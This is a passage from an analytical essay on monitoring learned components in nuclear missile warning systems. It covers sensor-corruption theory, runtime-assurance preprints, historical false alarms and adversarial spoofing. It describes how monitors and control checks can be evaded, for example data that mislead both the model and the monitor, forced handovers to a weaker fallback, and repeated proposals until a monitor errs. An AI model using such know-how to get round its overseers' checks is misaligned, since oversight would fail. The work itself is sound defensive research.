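|---|---|---|---|
| An input that exploits the model | The same altered data, which a different algorithm reads | Often, because the fixed rule does not share the model's flaw | A second rule that uses other features of the data |
| False data inserted upstream of both | The same false data | No, if the data describe a believable launch or a believable quiet scene | Authentication, or measurements that arrive by a separate path |
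| A staged physical signal | An accurate measurement of a misleading source | No, if the source meets the rule's conditions | A sensor that measures a different physical property |

The rule works best against inputs that exploit the model. Suppose a small change to the images makes the learned component ignore a source 20 units brighter than its surroundings. The adversary would have to remove more than half of the source's brightness to hide it from the rule as well, which is no longer a small change. Poisoned training data would also damage the learned component but not a hand-written rule.

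Engineers can verify the monitor's rule because it is simple, but its simplicity also makes it easy to predict. A capable adversary could look for data that mislead both the monitor and the machine learning model it checks.

Whether a monitor can detect inserted data depends on where the data enter. If they enter on a link that feeds only the learned component, the rule still receives the true images and the two will disagree, but both receive the same false data if the insertion happens before the link divides. Engineers can therefore improve the monitor's chances of detecting false data by giving it a separate connection that starts as close to the sensor as possible. Consistency checks like those in ASTM's standard will not stop false data that follow the physics of a real launch.

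A separate connection to the sensor does not help against a staged physical signal, because the data are already misleading when they leave the sensor. Only a measurement of something else, such as a radar echo, could distinguish the staged signal from a real attack.

The people who receive a warning are poorly placed to notice spoofing. Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues (2023) warn in *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* that analysts and policymakers often see only a system's output, without knowing which data it used or whether someone manipulated them. In their tabletop exercise, AI researchers and policy specialists advised a leader during a crisis among four fictional countries. Players often asked how they could be certain that nobody had poisoned the data, especially when they relied on a single system that combined several data streams. Some suggested going back to the last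 data they trusted, but it was unclear whether that was technically feasible.

### How many sensors it takes

The missing information usually has to come from other sensors, and the adversary may control some of those too. Secure state estimation is the branch of control theory that works out what engineers can still learn in that situation. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, describe the system with two equations:

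x(t+1) = A x(t)

y(t) = C x(t) + e(t)

Here x is the state, A describes how it changes from one step to the next, C describes what each sensor measures, and y is the list of readings. The adversary's changes to the readings, e, are zero for uncorrupted sensors and can take any value for corrupted ones. The engineers know A and C but not which sensors are corrupted. They assume that at most q are, and that the set of corrupted sensors doesn't change over time.

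Under these assumptions, engineers can recover the state if and only if the remaining sensors still determine it after any 2q sensors are removed. The number is 2q rather than q because corrupted sensors can be impossible to tell from uncorrupted ones. Suppose that only sensors 1 and 2 would read differently in states a and b, and that sensor 1 gives the reading for a while sensor 2 gives the reading for b. Either the state is a and sensor 2 is corrupted, or the state is b and sensor 1 is corrupted. Both explanations require only one corrupted sensor, so no calculation can decide between them.

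Detecting an attack requires fewer redundant sensors than recovering the true state. Lee, Shim and Eun (2018) show in *On Redundant Observability* that any corruption of up to q sensors is detectable if and only if the remaining sensors still determine the state after any q are removed. *Detection of Sensor Attack and Resilient State Estimation* (2018) makes the same distinction, between q for detection and 2q for recovery, for a class of nonlinear systems. This matters here because the equations of missile flight are nonlinear.

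If each sensor can determine the state on its own, both conditions become simple counts:

| Corrupted sensors, at most (q) | Sensors needed to reveal a conflict (q + 1) | Sensors needed to show which are wrong (2q + 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 |

Comparing two sensors can reveal that one is corrupted, but not which one. If an infrared satellite reports a missile and a radar that should detect it reports nothing, officials know only that one of them is wrong.

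The number of sensors is a less reliable guide when they measure different things. Suppose five sensors track an object moving at constant speed along a line. Two measure its position and three measure only its speed. Fawzi and colleagues prove that the number of corrupted sensors engineers can correct for is always less than half the total, so with five sensors they could correct for at most two. But if two possible states differ only in position, the three speed sensors give the same readings for both. Only the two position sensors can distinguish the states, so engineers cannot correct for even one corrupted sensor. They could still detect one, because either position sensor alone gives the position and, from successive readings, the speed.

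Collecting readings for longer doesn't remove this limit. Fawzi and colleagues show that once there are as many time steps as state variables, further readings cannot increase the number of corrupted sensors engineers can correct for.

These results assume that the honest sensors give perfect readings. For sensors with a known limit on their noise, Lee and colleagues raise an alarm only when a reading is further from the combined estimate than noise could explain. For two sensors that measure the same position to within 1 km, their formula triggers an alarm when the readings differ by more than about 2.8 km. An adversary who controls one sensor can stay below that difference, but then the average of the two readings is wrong by at most about 2.4 km. Without being detected, the adversary could therefore shift a missile's track slightly but could not invent a missile, as long as the other sensor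 was positioned to see one.

### When only the safety limit matters

Earlier guarantees for run-time assurance assumed that the monitor had access to the true state, or that its errors were random with a known distribution. A monitor doesn't always need the whole state, and Al-Eryani (2026) works out what it does need when an adversary controls some of its measurements, in the October preprint *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*.

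The example is a mobile phone network. A learned component shifts traffic between cells, and a monitor switches to a fallback before any cell becomes overloaded. Some of the monitor's data come from customers' phones, which an adversary can buy, and some come from counters inside the base stations. The main test network has six cells in a ring, with six measurement channels from phones and two from the base stations.

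Al-Eryani first considers a monitor that hands over only once the state has passed the trigger threshold. If measurements are free of noise and the handover is immediate, this monitor can guarantee safety against q corrupted channels exactly when the state remains determined after the removal of any 2q. (The "only if" half also requires that the learned component be able to drive the system into the states that the monitor cannot distinguish.)

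The second result relaxes the condition. Let H pick out the quantities that the safety limit mentions, so that Hx is all the monitor has to know. States may then remain indistinguishable after the removal of 2q channels, as long as they all have the same Hx. How much this helps depends on the safety limit:

| What the safety limit covers | Corrupted channels tolerated, out of eight |
|---|---|
| Every cell | 1 |
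| One cell | 2 |
| Two cells on opposite sides of the ring | 2 |
| Three cells, adjacent or alternating | 1 |
| Total load on the network | 3 |

A narrower question can be easier for a monitor to answer. With the five sensors on the moving object, if the monitor only has to determine whether the object is faster than any aircraft, it can use all five, because position measurements over time give speed. It can then tolerate two corrupted sensors, although it could not tolerate one when it had to determine the position.

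Missile warning could benefit in the same way, since a monitor may not need each missile's exact path or impact point to confirm that an attack is under way. But relaxing this requirement helps only when the measured quantities contain enough information to settle the question, and speed and position may not show whether a rocket carries a warhead.

A small modelling error can make a system appear to tolerate more corrupted channels than it does. Al-Eryani fitted a model to 400 samples of simulated data from the ring, with an error of about 0.14 percent. An exact test on the fitted model gave a tolerance of three channels, but the true tolerance was one. The error made some identical-looking states appear very slightly different, and any real sensor noise would hide such a difference. A claimed tolerance therefore means little unless engineers also state how large a difference they require.

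### Trusted channels

The general theory allows any sensor to be among the corrupted ones, but there may be some that the adversary cannot corrupt. A **trusted channel** is a source of measurements that engineers assume the adversary cannot influence. For example, someone who owns phones in Al-Eryani's network cannot write to a counter inside a base station.

This knowledge made no difference with two trusted counters, and the network still tolerated only one corrupted channel. With three, it raised the tolerance from two corrupted channels to six, which was every phone-derived channel in the network, because three counters can determine the state by themselves and the monitor can discard everything else.

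Tolerance depends on where engineers place the counters as well as how many they have. Before taking into account which channels were trusted, Al-Eryani found that two counters in neighboring cells gave a tolerance of two, while two on opposite sides of the ring gave only one. Al-Eryani warns against treating this as a general rule, because another network could give the opposite result.

In missile warning, whether a channel can be trusted depends on the kind of deception. A radar with its own processing and an authenticated link might be a trusted channel against inserted data, but authentication cannot make it trustworthy against staged signals, because the adversary controls what happens in the places the sensors watch. This case has no close equivalent to a base-station counter.

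Agreement among several programs is not a trusted channel. Al-Eryani tested a monitor that scored five software agents by how well each one's report matched what the others expected. When one agent was wrong, its score fell from 1.00 to 0.02. When the measurements were corrupted, every agent reasoned correctly from false data, and no score fell below 0.48 even as the network went far beyond its safety limit. A warning system that compared several learned detectors would have the same weakness if the detectors all used the same data.

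### Who controls the switch

When a monitor has too few uncompromised sensors, several states fit its data and it cannot tell which is real. It can still act safely if it finds a command that is safe in all of them. *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2024) presents a safety filter that searches for such a command, and shows that the number of states that fit is finite if the true state can still be determined after any q sensors are removed. *Secure Safety Filter* (2025) extended the approach to noisy sensors and applied it to a drone, and *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (2025) extended it to general nonlinear systems.

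Al-Eryani applies the same idea to the switch between a learned component and its fallback. The monitor hands over to the fallback as soon as any state that fits the data lies beyond the trigger threshold. In one simulation with a safety limit of 1, it handed over at step 13, and the load never rose above 0.58. A monitor that acted on a single state, which the adversary could select from those that fit the data, never handed over. The load passed the limit at step 16 and eventually reached about 53. A monitor using an ordinary least-squares estimate also handed over in time, at step 14, so the attack does not defeat every simple monitor.

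The cautious monitor never misses a dangerous state in a noise-free system, but it can trip when nothing is wrong. With noise of limited size, Al-Eryani gives a condition for avoiding needless handovers:

γ ≥ 2v/(τ − τ₀)

Here γ measures how strongly the remaining channels respond to a change in the safety quantity after any 2q channels are removed, and v is the noise limit. The trigger threshold is τ, and the learned component should stay in control up to the level τ₀. In one example γ is 0.913, τ is 0.30 and τ₀ is 0.20, so the condition holds for noise up to about 0.046. Above that noise level, the monitor can hand over control while the system is well within its limits.

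An adversary can also force a handover to the fallback on purpose. Al-Eryani finds that when too few channels are honest, an adversary who can drive the system to the trigger threshold can do this at any time. No monitor that reads only those channels can prevent it. The architecture has replaced an undetected safety failure with a visible loss of performance.

For a phone network, this is a good trade-off because customers get slower service but the network stays up. It is much less attractive for missile warning, because if the fallback is less sensitive than the learned component, an adversary could force the system onto it just before a real attack. Frequent handovers could also reduce operators' confidence in the system, and the history of false warnings already gives some reason for doubt. Players in the exercise by Wehsener and colleagues feared that policymakers would distrust a system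 with little credibility when it was right and trust it when it was wrong.

In Al-Eryani's most reassuring experiment, an adversary falsifies nothing and has many phones make real demands on one cell. The fallback kept the network safe when this added up to two sessions per period, but failed at five because it lacked the capacity. The monitor worked correctly in both cases, since real traffic can overload a cell whatever the motive behind it. This result does not apply to missile warning, because a staged heat source is harmless in itself. The danger is that someone will mistake it for a missile, and measuring it accurately does not prevent that.

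### A limit on every monitor

The results so far depend on a model of how the system moves. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, a September preprint, prove a limit that needs no such model. It applies whenever an action is right in one situation and wrong in another that looks similar. In missile warning, the action could be to approve an attack alert, which is right if the attack is real and wrong if it is spoofed. The limit is

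ᾱ + β + δ ≥ 1

and its terms are as follows:

- ᾱ is the permitted risk, the highest acceptable probability that the monitor approves anything it should reject when the attack is spoofed.
- β is the highest acceptable probability that the monitor withholds approval when the attack is real. The monitor's usefulness is 1 − β.
- δ is the difference between the two situations in the data available to the monitor. For any pattern in the data, take its probability in a real attack and its probability in a spoofed one. The largest gap between the two, over all possible patterns, is δ.

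If the attack is spoofed, the monitor approves the alert with probability at most ᾱ. Its decision depends only on the data and perhaps its own randomness, so the probability of approval can be at most δ higher in a real attack. The monitor therefore approves a real alert with probability at most ᾱ + δ, which gives 1 − β ≤ ᾱ + δ.

With a permitted risk of 1 percent, the limit gives:

| Difference in the data (δ) | Highest possible usefulness |
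|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 5% | 6% |
| 50% | 51% |
| 98% | 99% |

If δ were 5 percent, a monitor that approves at most 1 percent of spoofed attacks would thus approve at most 6 percent of real ones. Requiring the monitor to approve 99 percent of real attacks would mean approving at least 94 percent of spoofed ones. Better software cannot improve on either figure, because the limit holds for any method that uses the same data.

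δ measures how well the data separate the two situations, which has little to do with how different the images look. If every spoofed image differed from every real one by a single telltale pixel, δ would be 1 and a perfect monitor would be possible. If the images differed greatly from one launch to the next but followed the same statistics in real and spoofed attacks, δ would be 0.

Nobody can measure δ for a nuclear attack in advance, because the adversary chooses the deception and there are no recordings of a real attack to compare it with. Engineers can still use the limit to judge claims about a monitor. A claim that a monitor passes 99 percent of real attacks and 1 percent of spoofed ones implies that δ is at least 98 percent, and whoever makes the claim should be able to say which measurements make δ that large.

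More measurements can raise δ. For linear systems with Gaussian noise, Wan and colleagues derive an upper limit on δ that grows with the square root of the number of measurements, so a limit of 5 percent for one measurement becomes 50 percent for 100. But if the two situations produce exactly the same statistics, δ stays at zero however long the monitor runs.

Wan and colleagues point out that a system can still be safe when its monitor cannot distinguish two situations. One way is to rule out the dangerous situation at design time, as strong authentication might do for some kinds of inserted data. Another is to allow only actions that are acceptable in both situations. For example, a drone that cannot determine which of two positions it is in might have a route that is safe from either. Similarly, warning officials could report that the evidence is ambiguous and ask for more. This is acceptable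 whether or not the attack is real, but only while there is time to wait for an answer.

### More candidates, more errors

A monitor with a low error rate on each decision can still have a high error rate overall. Wan and colleagues consider a monitor that wrongly approves an unacceptable proposal 5 percent of the time. If the learned component submits one unacceptable proposal after another until the monitor approves one, and the errors are independent, the probability of a wrong approval within ten tries is

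1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

After 50 tries it is 92 percent. Trying again after a rejection is a normal way to operate such software, so this can happen even if the learned component isn't malicious.

The probability of at least one error in ten proposals depends on how the monitor's errors are correlated. If the monitor made the same error on all ten proposals or on none, the probability would stay at 5 percent. If it never made an error on more than one of the ten, the probability would be 50 percent, which is the worst case. The probability would probably be closer to 5 percent for a monitor that examined the same few images ten times than for one that examined ten unrelated events.

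In missile warning, the risk that the monitor approves a false track can grow in many ways. A learned detector may propose many possible tracks from one set of images, and each gives the monitor another chance to make this error. So does a design in which the monitor rejects a report and requests a second analysis, as in Synergistic Simplex.

The remedy is to limit the probability that the monitor approves any unacceptable proposal from the whole set. For ten candidates, engineers could permit an error probability of 0.5 percent on each, which keeps the total at or below 5 percent. With a δ of 5 percent, this stricter test lowers the highest possible usefulness for a single candidate from 10 to 5.5 percent.

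### From control systems to missile warning

Both 2026 preprints are unreviewed drafts about control systems, and neither discusses missile warning. The manuscript by Wan and colleagues is marked "Draft v0.5". Their limit is still easy to trust, because a reader can check the proof in a few minutes. It applies to any decision based on data, so it applies unchanged to attack alerts.

Less of Al-Eryani's work carries over. The argument that enough honest channels make a monitor reliable rests on the established result by Fawzi and colleagues, but the figures come from a simplified linear model, mostly of a single ring of six cells, and Al-Eryani had not yet released the code. In the preprint, Al-Eryani claims the mechanisms but not the particular numbers. "Two to six" illustrates well what trusted channels can do, but it is not an estimate for a network of satellites and radars.

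All the sensor-counting results also require a limit on how many sensors the adversary controls, and that limit is hard to justify in missile warning. Fawzi and colleagues count an attack on a communication link as an attack on the sensor behind it. An intruder in a shared ground system could corrupt the data from every satellite connected to it, so ten satellites might provide only one independent channel. Similarly, if the monitor received both satellite and radar data only through FORGE, a security failure there could mean the two were no longer independent. Engineers would do better to count separate paths from sensor to monitor.

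The set of corrupted channels may change over time. Fawzi and colleagues consider a fixed set realistic when taking over a sensor is slow compared with producing an estimate. Al-Eryani adds that an adversary who switches between channels can defeat some systems that would withstand an attack on a fixed set. A warning system that runs for years gives an intruder time to gain access to several channels and choose among them later.

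Staged signals fit the theory worst. Every sensor is working correctly, so q is zero, and the estimate of what is physically there can be perfectly accurate. Engineers can include such signals in the count only by grouping sensors by what they measure. A heat source that imitates a missile would mislead ten infrared satellites as easily as one, so for this purpose the ten count as one sensor and a radar counts as a second. A staged heat source with no matching radar echo would create a conflict between them, but the count alone would not show whether the satellites had detected a decoy or the radar had missed a missile.

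## Independent sensors as the check on a false attack picture

Warning systems already have a simple monitor, dual phenomenology, which requires two types of sensor to agree. In their 1980 report to the Senate Armed Services Committee, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Hart and Goldwater call this requirement a critical and long-standing part of the American design.

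Checking a warning against a second type of sensor works because few harmless events look like a missile on both infrared and radar. In 1960 a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the Moon and reported a missile attack, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), an introduction to declassified records of false alarms. A satellite looking for the heat of rocket plumes would have found none. Sunlit clouds can cause a false alarm on an infrared satellite, but a radar would detect no missile.

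Suppose each type of sensor has a probability p of producing a convincing false attack on any given day, and c is the probability that a single fault or deception produces the same false attack in both. For small values,

P(both show a false attack) ≈ p² + c

Suppose each of two sensors has a 1 percent chance of reporting a false attack on any given day. If their errors are independent, both will report one on the same day about once in 27 years. If there is also a 0.1 percent daily chance that a shared cause makes both report a false attack, this will happen about every two and a half years. Requiring both sensors to report an attack also means missing more real ones. If each independently detects 99 percent of real attacks, both detect only 98 percent.

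### How long the second sensor takes

Infrared satellites can detect a launch almost at once. SBIRS images the whole Earth every ten seconds, according to CSIS's *Space-based Infrared System (SBIRS)*, so the hypothetical launch rule that needs five consecutive images would take about 40 seconds from the first to the last. A radar has to wait until the missile rises above its horizon. On a smooth Earth of radius r, it can detect an object at height h no farther away than

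d = r · arccos(r/(r + h))

where d is the distance along the ground. For a missile 1,000 km up, d is about 3,400 km. For a weapon gliding at 50 km, it is only about 800 km.

The delay therefore depends on the weapon. The National Security Archive gives warning times for Cold War satellites and radars. The Space Review describes the Soviet fractional orbital bombardment system, which would have flown part of an orbit and come down from an unexpected direction. The Mitchell Institute (2022) says that SBIRS cannot track a hypersonic glide vehicle after it separates from its booster.

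| Weapon | Infrared satellites | Radar |
|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental missile, about 30 minutes' flight | 25 to 30 minutes before impact | About 15 minutes before impact |
| Submarine missile fired near the coast | Shortly after launch | 3 to 7 minutes before impact |
| Fractional orbital weapon | Shortly after launch | Possibly only 5 minutes before impact |
| Hypersonic glide vehicle at 50 km and 3 km/s | While the booster burns | Less than 5 minutes before it reaches the radar |

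The last radar figure follows from the horizon formula.

Radar cannot confirm or refute a satellite report of an intercontinental missile for roughly 10 to 15 minutes, because a real missile would still be below the horizon. Radar can refute a false report of submarine-launched missiles much sooner, but hardly any time remains afterward. William Odom, a White House military aide, once received a call about a submarine-launched missile off Oregon. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*, he later said the false alarm had made him wonder how to use the "remaining four or five minutes".

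Leaders who want to launch before the warheads land need some of this time for the launch itself. *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu et al., 2023) puts the minimum launch sequence at five minutes. If radar confirms an intercontinental attack 15 minutes before impact, officials have about 10 minutes to assess it, brief the president and get a decision. They have 2 minutes if radar confirms a submarine attack 7 minutes before impact.

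### Three attacks that never happened

Four incidents show what the check can do in practice:

| Date | What the warning showed | Evidence against an attack | Time taken | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | A mass missile raid on North America | The sensors had detected no launches | About six minutes, by the usual account | Test data in live computers |
| 3 June 1980 | Changing numbers of missiles | Direct sensor data showed no launches | Officers rejected it within minutes | A faulty chip |
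| 26 September 1983 | Five missiles from the United States | Radar would have found no missiles | The duty officer rejected it within minutes | Sunlight reflected from clouds |
| 25 January 1995 | A possible submarine missile off Norway | The rocket was not heading for Russia | Several minutes, by most accounts | A real research rocket |

The American incidents are much better documented. No comparable official investigation of the other two appears to be public, and their details come largely from participants and journalists.

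In November 1979, NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defense command, was running tests on its computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack. The simulated attack appeared simultaneously on the live warning display and on screens at the National Military Command Center and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard.

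Press reports blamed the failure on someone loading the wrong tape. The National Security Archive calls that a distortion, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the exact failure could not be reproduced. Congress's audit office, the GAO, concluded in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) that test data had entered the live system by mistake. NORAD then built a separate test center for $16 million.

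Robert Gates, then a White House aide and later CIA director, wrote that national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski was a minute from calling President Carter when he heard that other warning systems showed no launches. Odom's account of a single missile off Oregon suggests that Gates may have merged two alarms. But the simulated attack had begun inside the computers, so the sensors had no launches to detect.

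The sensor data was decisive because a consistency check on the test attack's trajectories might have found nothing wrong. A test attack has to look realistic to be useful. In June 1980, by contrast, the false data did not look like an attack.

NORAD tested its communication lines by constantly sending messages in the same format as an attack warning, with zeros in place of the missile counts. A 46-cent chip in the equipment that assembled these messages began replacing zeros with 2s at random, so 000 could become 002 or 200. At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC's staff called NORAD, where the staff had no sign of a launch and no display of what their own equipment was sending.

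The satellites and the PAVE PAWS radar, which watched for submarine-launched missiles, sent data directly to all four main command posts as well as through NORAD. Hart and Goldwater report that officers rejected the warning for three reasons: the sensors showed no missiles, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different command posts had different numbers. The arrangement was weaker for intercontinental missiles. The radars that tracked them sent data only to NORAD, so the other posts could check a false count against satellite data but not radar data.

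In the usual account, the false alarm of September 1983 began when sunlight reflecting from high clouds led a Soviet satellite system to report one American launch and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reasoned that a first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and he told his superiors that the alarm was false. Real missiles would have taken many minutes to come within range of Soviet radars, so he had to decide before he could check the satellite report against radar.

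Petrov's job was to report, and other people would have had to order a launch. *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (The World, 2015) therefore overstates his role when it says that only his doubt stopped a retaliatory launch. His reasoning, that a real attack would involve more than a few missiles, would also be a poor rule for a machine. An adversary could fake 500 missiles as easily as five, and a real attack aimed only at leaders might begin with a few.

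A second infrared satellite might have exposed the error sooner than radar. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, examined a redacted 2011 instruction from US Strategic Command, parts of which may since have been replaced. For regional warning, the instruction gave satellite coverage the top rating only if two sensors could view the whole area from different angles. A reflection that dazzles one satellite will often miss another. But both satellites would still detect a staged heat source, so a second viewing angle does not replace radar.

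### A rocket that was really there

In January 1995, Russian radar operators detected a rocket climbing off the Norwegian coast, where an American submarine might have been. The alarm reached President Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase. Tracking showed that the rocket would not hit Russia. It was carrying instruments to study the northern lights. Norway had given notice of the launch, but the radar crew had apparently not received it.

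A second sensor would have made this alarm more convincing. An infrared satellite with a view of the launch would have detected the rocket's motor, confirming the radar detection. Both detections would have been correct, but officials would still have had to work out what the rocket was for.

More tracking can answer part of that question. If air resistance and the Earth's curvature are ignored, a missile's maximum range is v²/g, where v is its speed when the motor stops and g is the acceleration of gravity. The range is about 900 km at 3 km/s and about 2,500 km at 5 km/s, so it remains uncertain until the motor stops.

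Two American alarms were of the same type. In October 1979, the Mount Hebo radar in Oregon picked up an old rocket body about to fall from orbit, and the system reported a launch and an impact point. In March 1980, Soviet forces fired four submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands in a training exercise, and the range of possible impact points for one of them appeared to include the United States. GAO warned that such errors could recur because no system can cover every exception.

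If the right people had seen Norway's notice, they would have known at once what the 1995 rocket was. Launch notices are therefore useful extra information, but an adversary could announce a research flight and launch a weapon instead.

### What the rules did and what people did

In June 1980, SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bomber and tanker crews on any indication of attack. This fixed rule escalated the response to one false channel, and the crews went to their aircraft and started the engines. Officers had to compare that channel with the sensors themselves.

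The duty officer at the National Military Command Center called a threat assessment conference, partly to make sure everyone knew that there was no threat. The conference automatically prompted the Pacific Command's airborne command post to prepare for takeoff, and the plane left the ground even though NORAD's commander had already confirmed that no attack was under way.

SAC later changed its rule to require the duty officer, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's message with data received directly from the sensors before alerting the crews. Officers had previously made this check on their own judgment. It was now a written requirement, although a person still carried it out.

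The 1980 incident also shows why it matters which action a two-sensor rule covers. Hart and Goldwater defended the early start of the bombers' engines as prudent, since the aircraft would have had only minutes to escape an attack and the crews could shut the engines down. Launching a missile needs much stronger evidence because nobody can recall one after launch.

Even reversible steps carry some risk if the other side can see them. Journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might respond to an American alert and start a chain reaction. An unnamed defense official would not rule it out and could only hope that the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

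Observers also disagreed about how dangerous the false alarms had been. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the country had come nowhere near nuclear war. GAO testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The political scientist Scott Sagan argued, according to a summary by the National Security Archive, that the same errors could have ended worse during a crisis or alongside a Soviet missile test. These views are compatible. The safeguards worked in June 1980, but in peacetime and against an error that made little sense.

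The wider record also shows that people could dismiss false warnings but not how reliably they would have recognized a real one, because none of the events in it was an attack. From January 1979 to June 1980, American officers held 3,703 routine conferences about sensor readings and 147 about possible threats to North America, about seven a day in all. Hart and Goldwater list four that led to a threat assessment conference. GAO adds a fifth, on 6 June, but according to the White House memo *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that day, officers dealt with the alarm at a lower level.

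### An adversary who knows the check

None of the four incidents involved an opponent. An adversary who knows how the sensors are combined can choose the easier target:

| Rule for issuing a warning | To create a false warning | To hide a real attack |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor is enough | Deceive either sensor | Deceive or blind both |
| Both must agree | Deceive both | Deceive or blind either sensor |

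Requiring sensors to agree protects against false warnings of an attack but makes it easier for an adversary to hide a real one. Falcone and colleagues think a major nuclear power is more likely to hide real missiles, to shorten the time its opponent has to respond. They think a smaller state or a terrorist group is more likely to fake an attack, perhaps to start a war between two other countries. These are only judgments about motive, but they suggest a warning system has to be designed to handle both errors.

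Deceiving both sensors is hard if their data travel separately. An intruder would have to fake a plume for the satellite and a matching track for the radar, with the right delay between them. If both sets of data pass through one computer, the intruder may need to enter only that computer, as the test data did by accident in 1979. A state could also launch a real rocket on a threatening path, which both sensors would correctly confirm without any intrusion. The two-sensor rule at least forces the adversary to launch a real rocket in this case, and the launch point would give officials some evidence of who was responsible.

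An adversary could also build a false attack picture around a real launch. Hayes cites a figure of 6 to 20 missiles in a quiet shift at Buckley, so a second sensor often has a real launch to confirm. If an intruder turned one real launch into 50 in the satellite data, a monitor that checked only whether radar had also detected a missile would accept the result. The monitor has to compare the number of missiles, their launch points, their times and their paths across both sensors.

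An adversary could exploit the radar's delay. For 10 to 15 minutes, radar could not contradict false satellite data about an intercontinental attack, and leaders might feel pressure to act during that time. Falcone and colleagues propose that a president be able to order a delayed strike and cancel it if the warning proves false. The delay would give officials time to check the warning against radar or see whether any warheads land. Falcone and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary might deceive several systems, provoke the order and then cut communications, but they argue that the delay and other communication routes would still leave time to cancel. That is plausible, though the proposal moves some of the risk from the warning sensors to the cancellation message.

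Blinding the second sensor leaves the first without a check. Postol (2022) describes how X-rays from a high-altitude nuclear explosion would ionize the air at altitudes of about 60 to 80 km, and how the ionized air would absorb radar signals. His example is a Russian radar, but the same physics applies to any country's radar. The explosion would itself be strong evidence of an attack, and the United States has separate sensors for detecting it. Losing a sensor to sabotage, jamming or a power failure would be more ambiguous.

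Officials need a rule for when a radar is unavailable. If they still require two sensors, an adversary can block the warning by disabling the radar. If they accept the satellite alone, the adversary can try to deceive it. The 2011 instruction rated infrared or radar coverage green if the system covered at least 75 percent of a threat area, which shows that planners expected incomplete coverage. If each system covered exactly 75 percent, the overlap could be as small as 50 percent of the area, so two green ratings do not guarantee that the two-sensor check is available everywhere.

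An adversary might even want independent sensors to expose a false attack, because a series of obvious false alarms could keep staff busy or teach them to expect another false alarm when the real attack began. In June 1980, an air of confusion remained after the officers had recognized the error. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the command posts could have handled a real attack that followed stray and erroneous data.

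### Combining the data in one system

There is a good case for combining satellite and radar data in FORGE, the Space Force's new ground system. Sodders quotes an officer as saying that much of the older data was stovepiped, or held in separate systems that did not share it. Combining the data can produce better tracks. Saltini and colleagues expect that AI could merge sensor data faster, with fewer false alarms and a better chance of telling warheads from decoys.

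Fusion can also detect a missile that neither sensor would report alone. Suppose a faint satellite reading is 20 times as likely when a missile is present as when none is, and so is a faint radar reading. If the system reports a missile only when this ratio reaches 100, neither reading is enough on its own. If the errors in the two readings are independent, the ratios multiply to 400 and the system reports the missile.

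Multiplying the two ratios is wrong if both readings come from the same fault or intrusion. The second reading is then a copy of the first and adds no evidence, so the combined ratio should remain 20, but the computer would still calculate 400. The benefit of fusion therefore depends on the readings being independent, and a shared processing system can weaken that independence.

A fused score can also unintentionally bypass the two-sensor rule. Suppose falsified satellite data produce a ratio of 10,000, while radar that should detect the missile finds nothing, for a ratio of 0.05. The combined ratio is 500, so the system reports a missile even though the radar evidence is against one. To preserve dual phenomenology, designers would have to require minimum support from each sensor as well as a high combined ratio.

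Sharing a system also makes it harder for people to notice an error. In June 1980, officers could compare NORAD's message with direct sensor data, and the command posts' displays disagreed. A single fused picture would have removed the disagreement between displays, and perhaps the chance to check the message against direct sensor data. A 1986 GAO report, which The IT Law Wiki summarizes, found that the four command centers' computers did not process and display warning data identically. Identical processing and displays would prevent misunderstandings but could also give every center the same error.

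Hayes fears that an error in regional missile warning could now spread to national warning through a centralized system within minutes, whereas the loosely connected commands of the 1980s might have contained it. The 2011 instruction accepted more false reports in regional warning, where missiles may arrive very quickly, but demanded unambiguous reports for nuclear warning. The two networks nevertheless used some of the same satellites and ground stations. Hayes describes the network but cites no case in which an error spread this way. Still, a fault in the shared equipment could affect both networks.

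Extra communication lines do not necessarily help detect altered sensor reports. According to the instruction, reports traveled to the correlation center by a fast route and a slower one built to survive an attack. When the fast copy arrived first, the computer discarded the slow one as a duplicate. The second route made delivery more likely, but the computer did not compare the two copies, so it could miss a change made on one route.

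Engineers could keep most of the benefits of fusion by keeping it separate from the check. FORGE would combine the data and produce the best available tracks. A small monitor outside FORGE would receive satellite and radar detections by other routes and test whether each sensor supported those tracks. The routes would need separate processing and access controls, or one intruder could still change both. SAC's revised rule of 1980 was a manual version of this design. The Space Force does not appear to have said publicly whether the radars will keep a path to the command centers that bypasses FORGE.

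## What the fallback reports and which capability is lost

A self-driving car can brake to a full stop when its monitor trips, but a missile warning system can't safely go silent, because officials will read its silence as a report that nothing is happening. Under the ASTM standard, the monitor disengages the learned component and starts the fallback. To apply this to a warning system, someone must first decide what the fallback will report.

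The people who receive warnings have long expected an answer. In the days of Strategic Air Command, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch*, NORAD's command director contacted sensor sites around the world after each detected launch, then quickly told the other command posts whether the launch threatened North America. The 2011 instruction that Hayes examined requires US Strategic Command to give the assessment if the responsible command cannot, and requires strategic warning to be "timely, accurate, continuous, unambiguous". Warning would not be continuous if the system's fallback were to shut down, or unambiguous if it were to answer "unknown".

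### Four possible reports

| Report after the monitor trips | Error it risks | Effect on decision time |
|---|---|---|
| "No attack" | Missed attack | Officials lose the time until another sensor detects the missiles |
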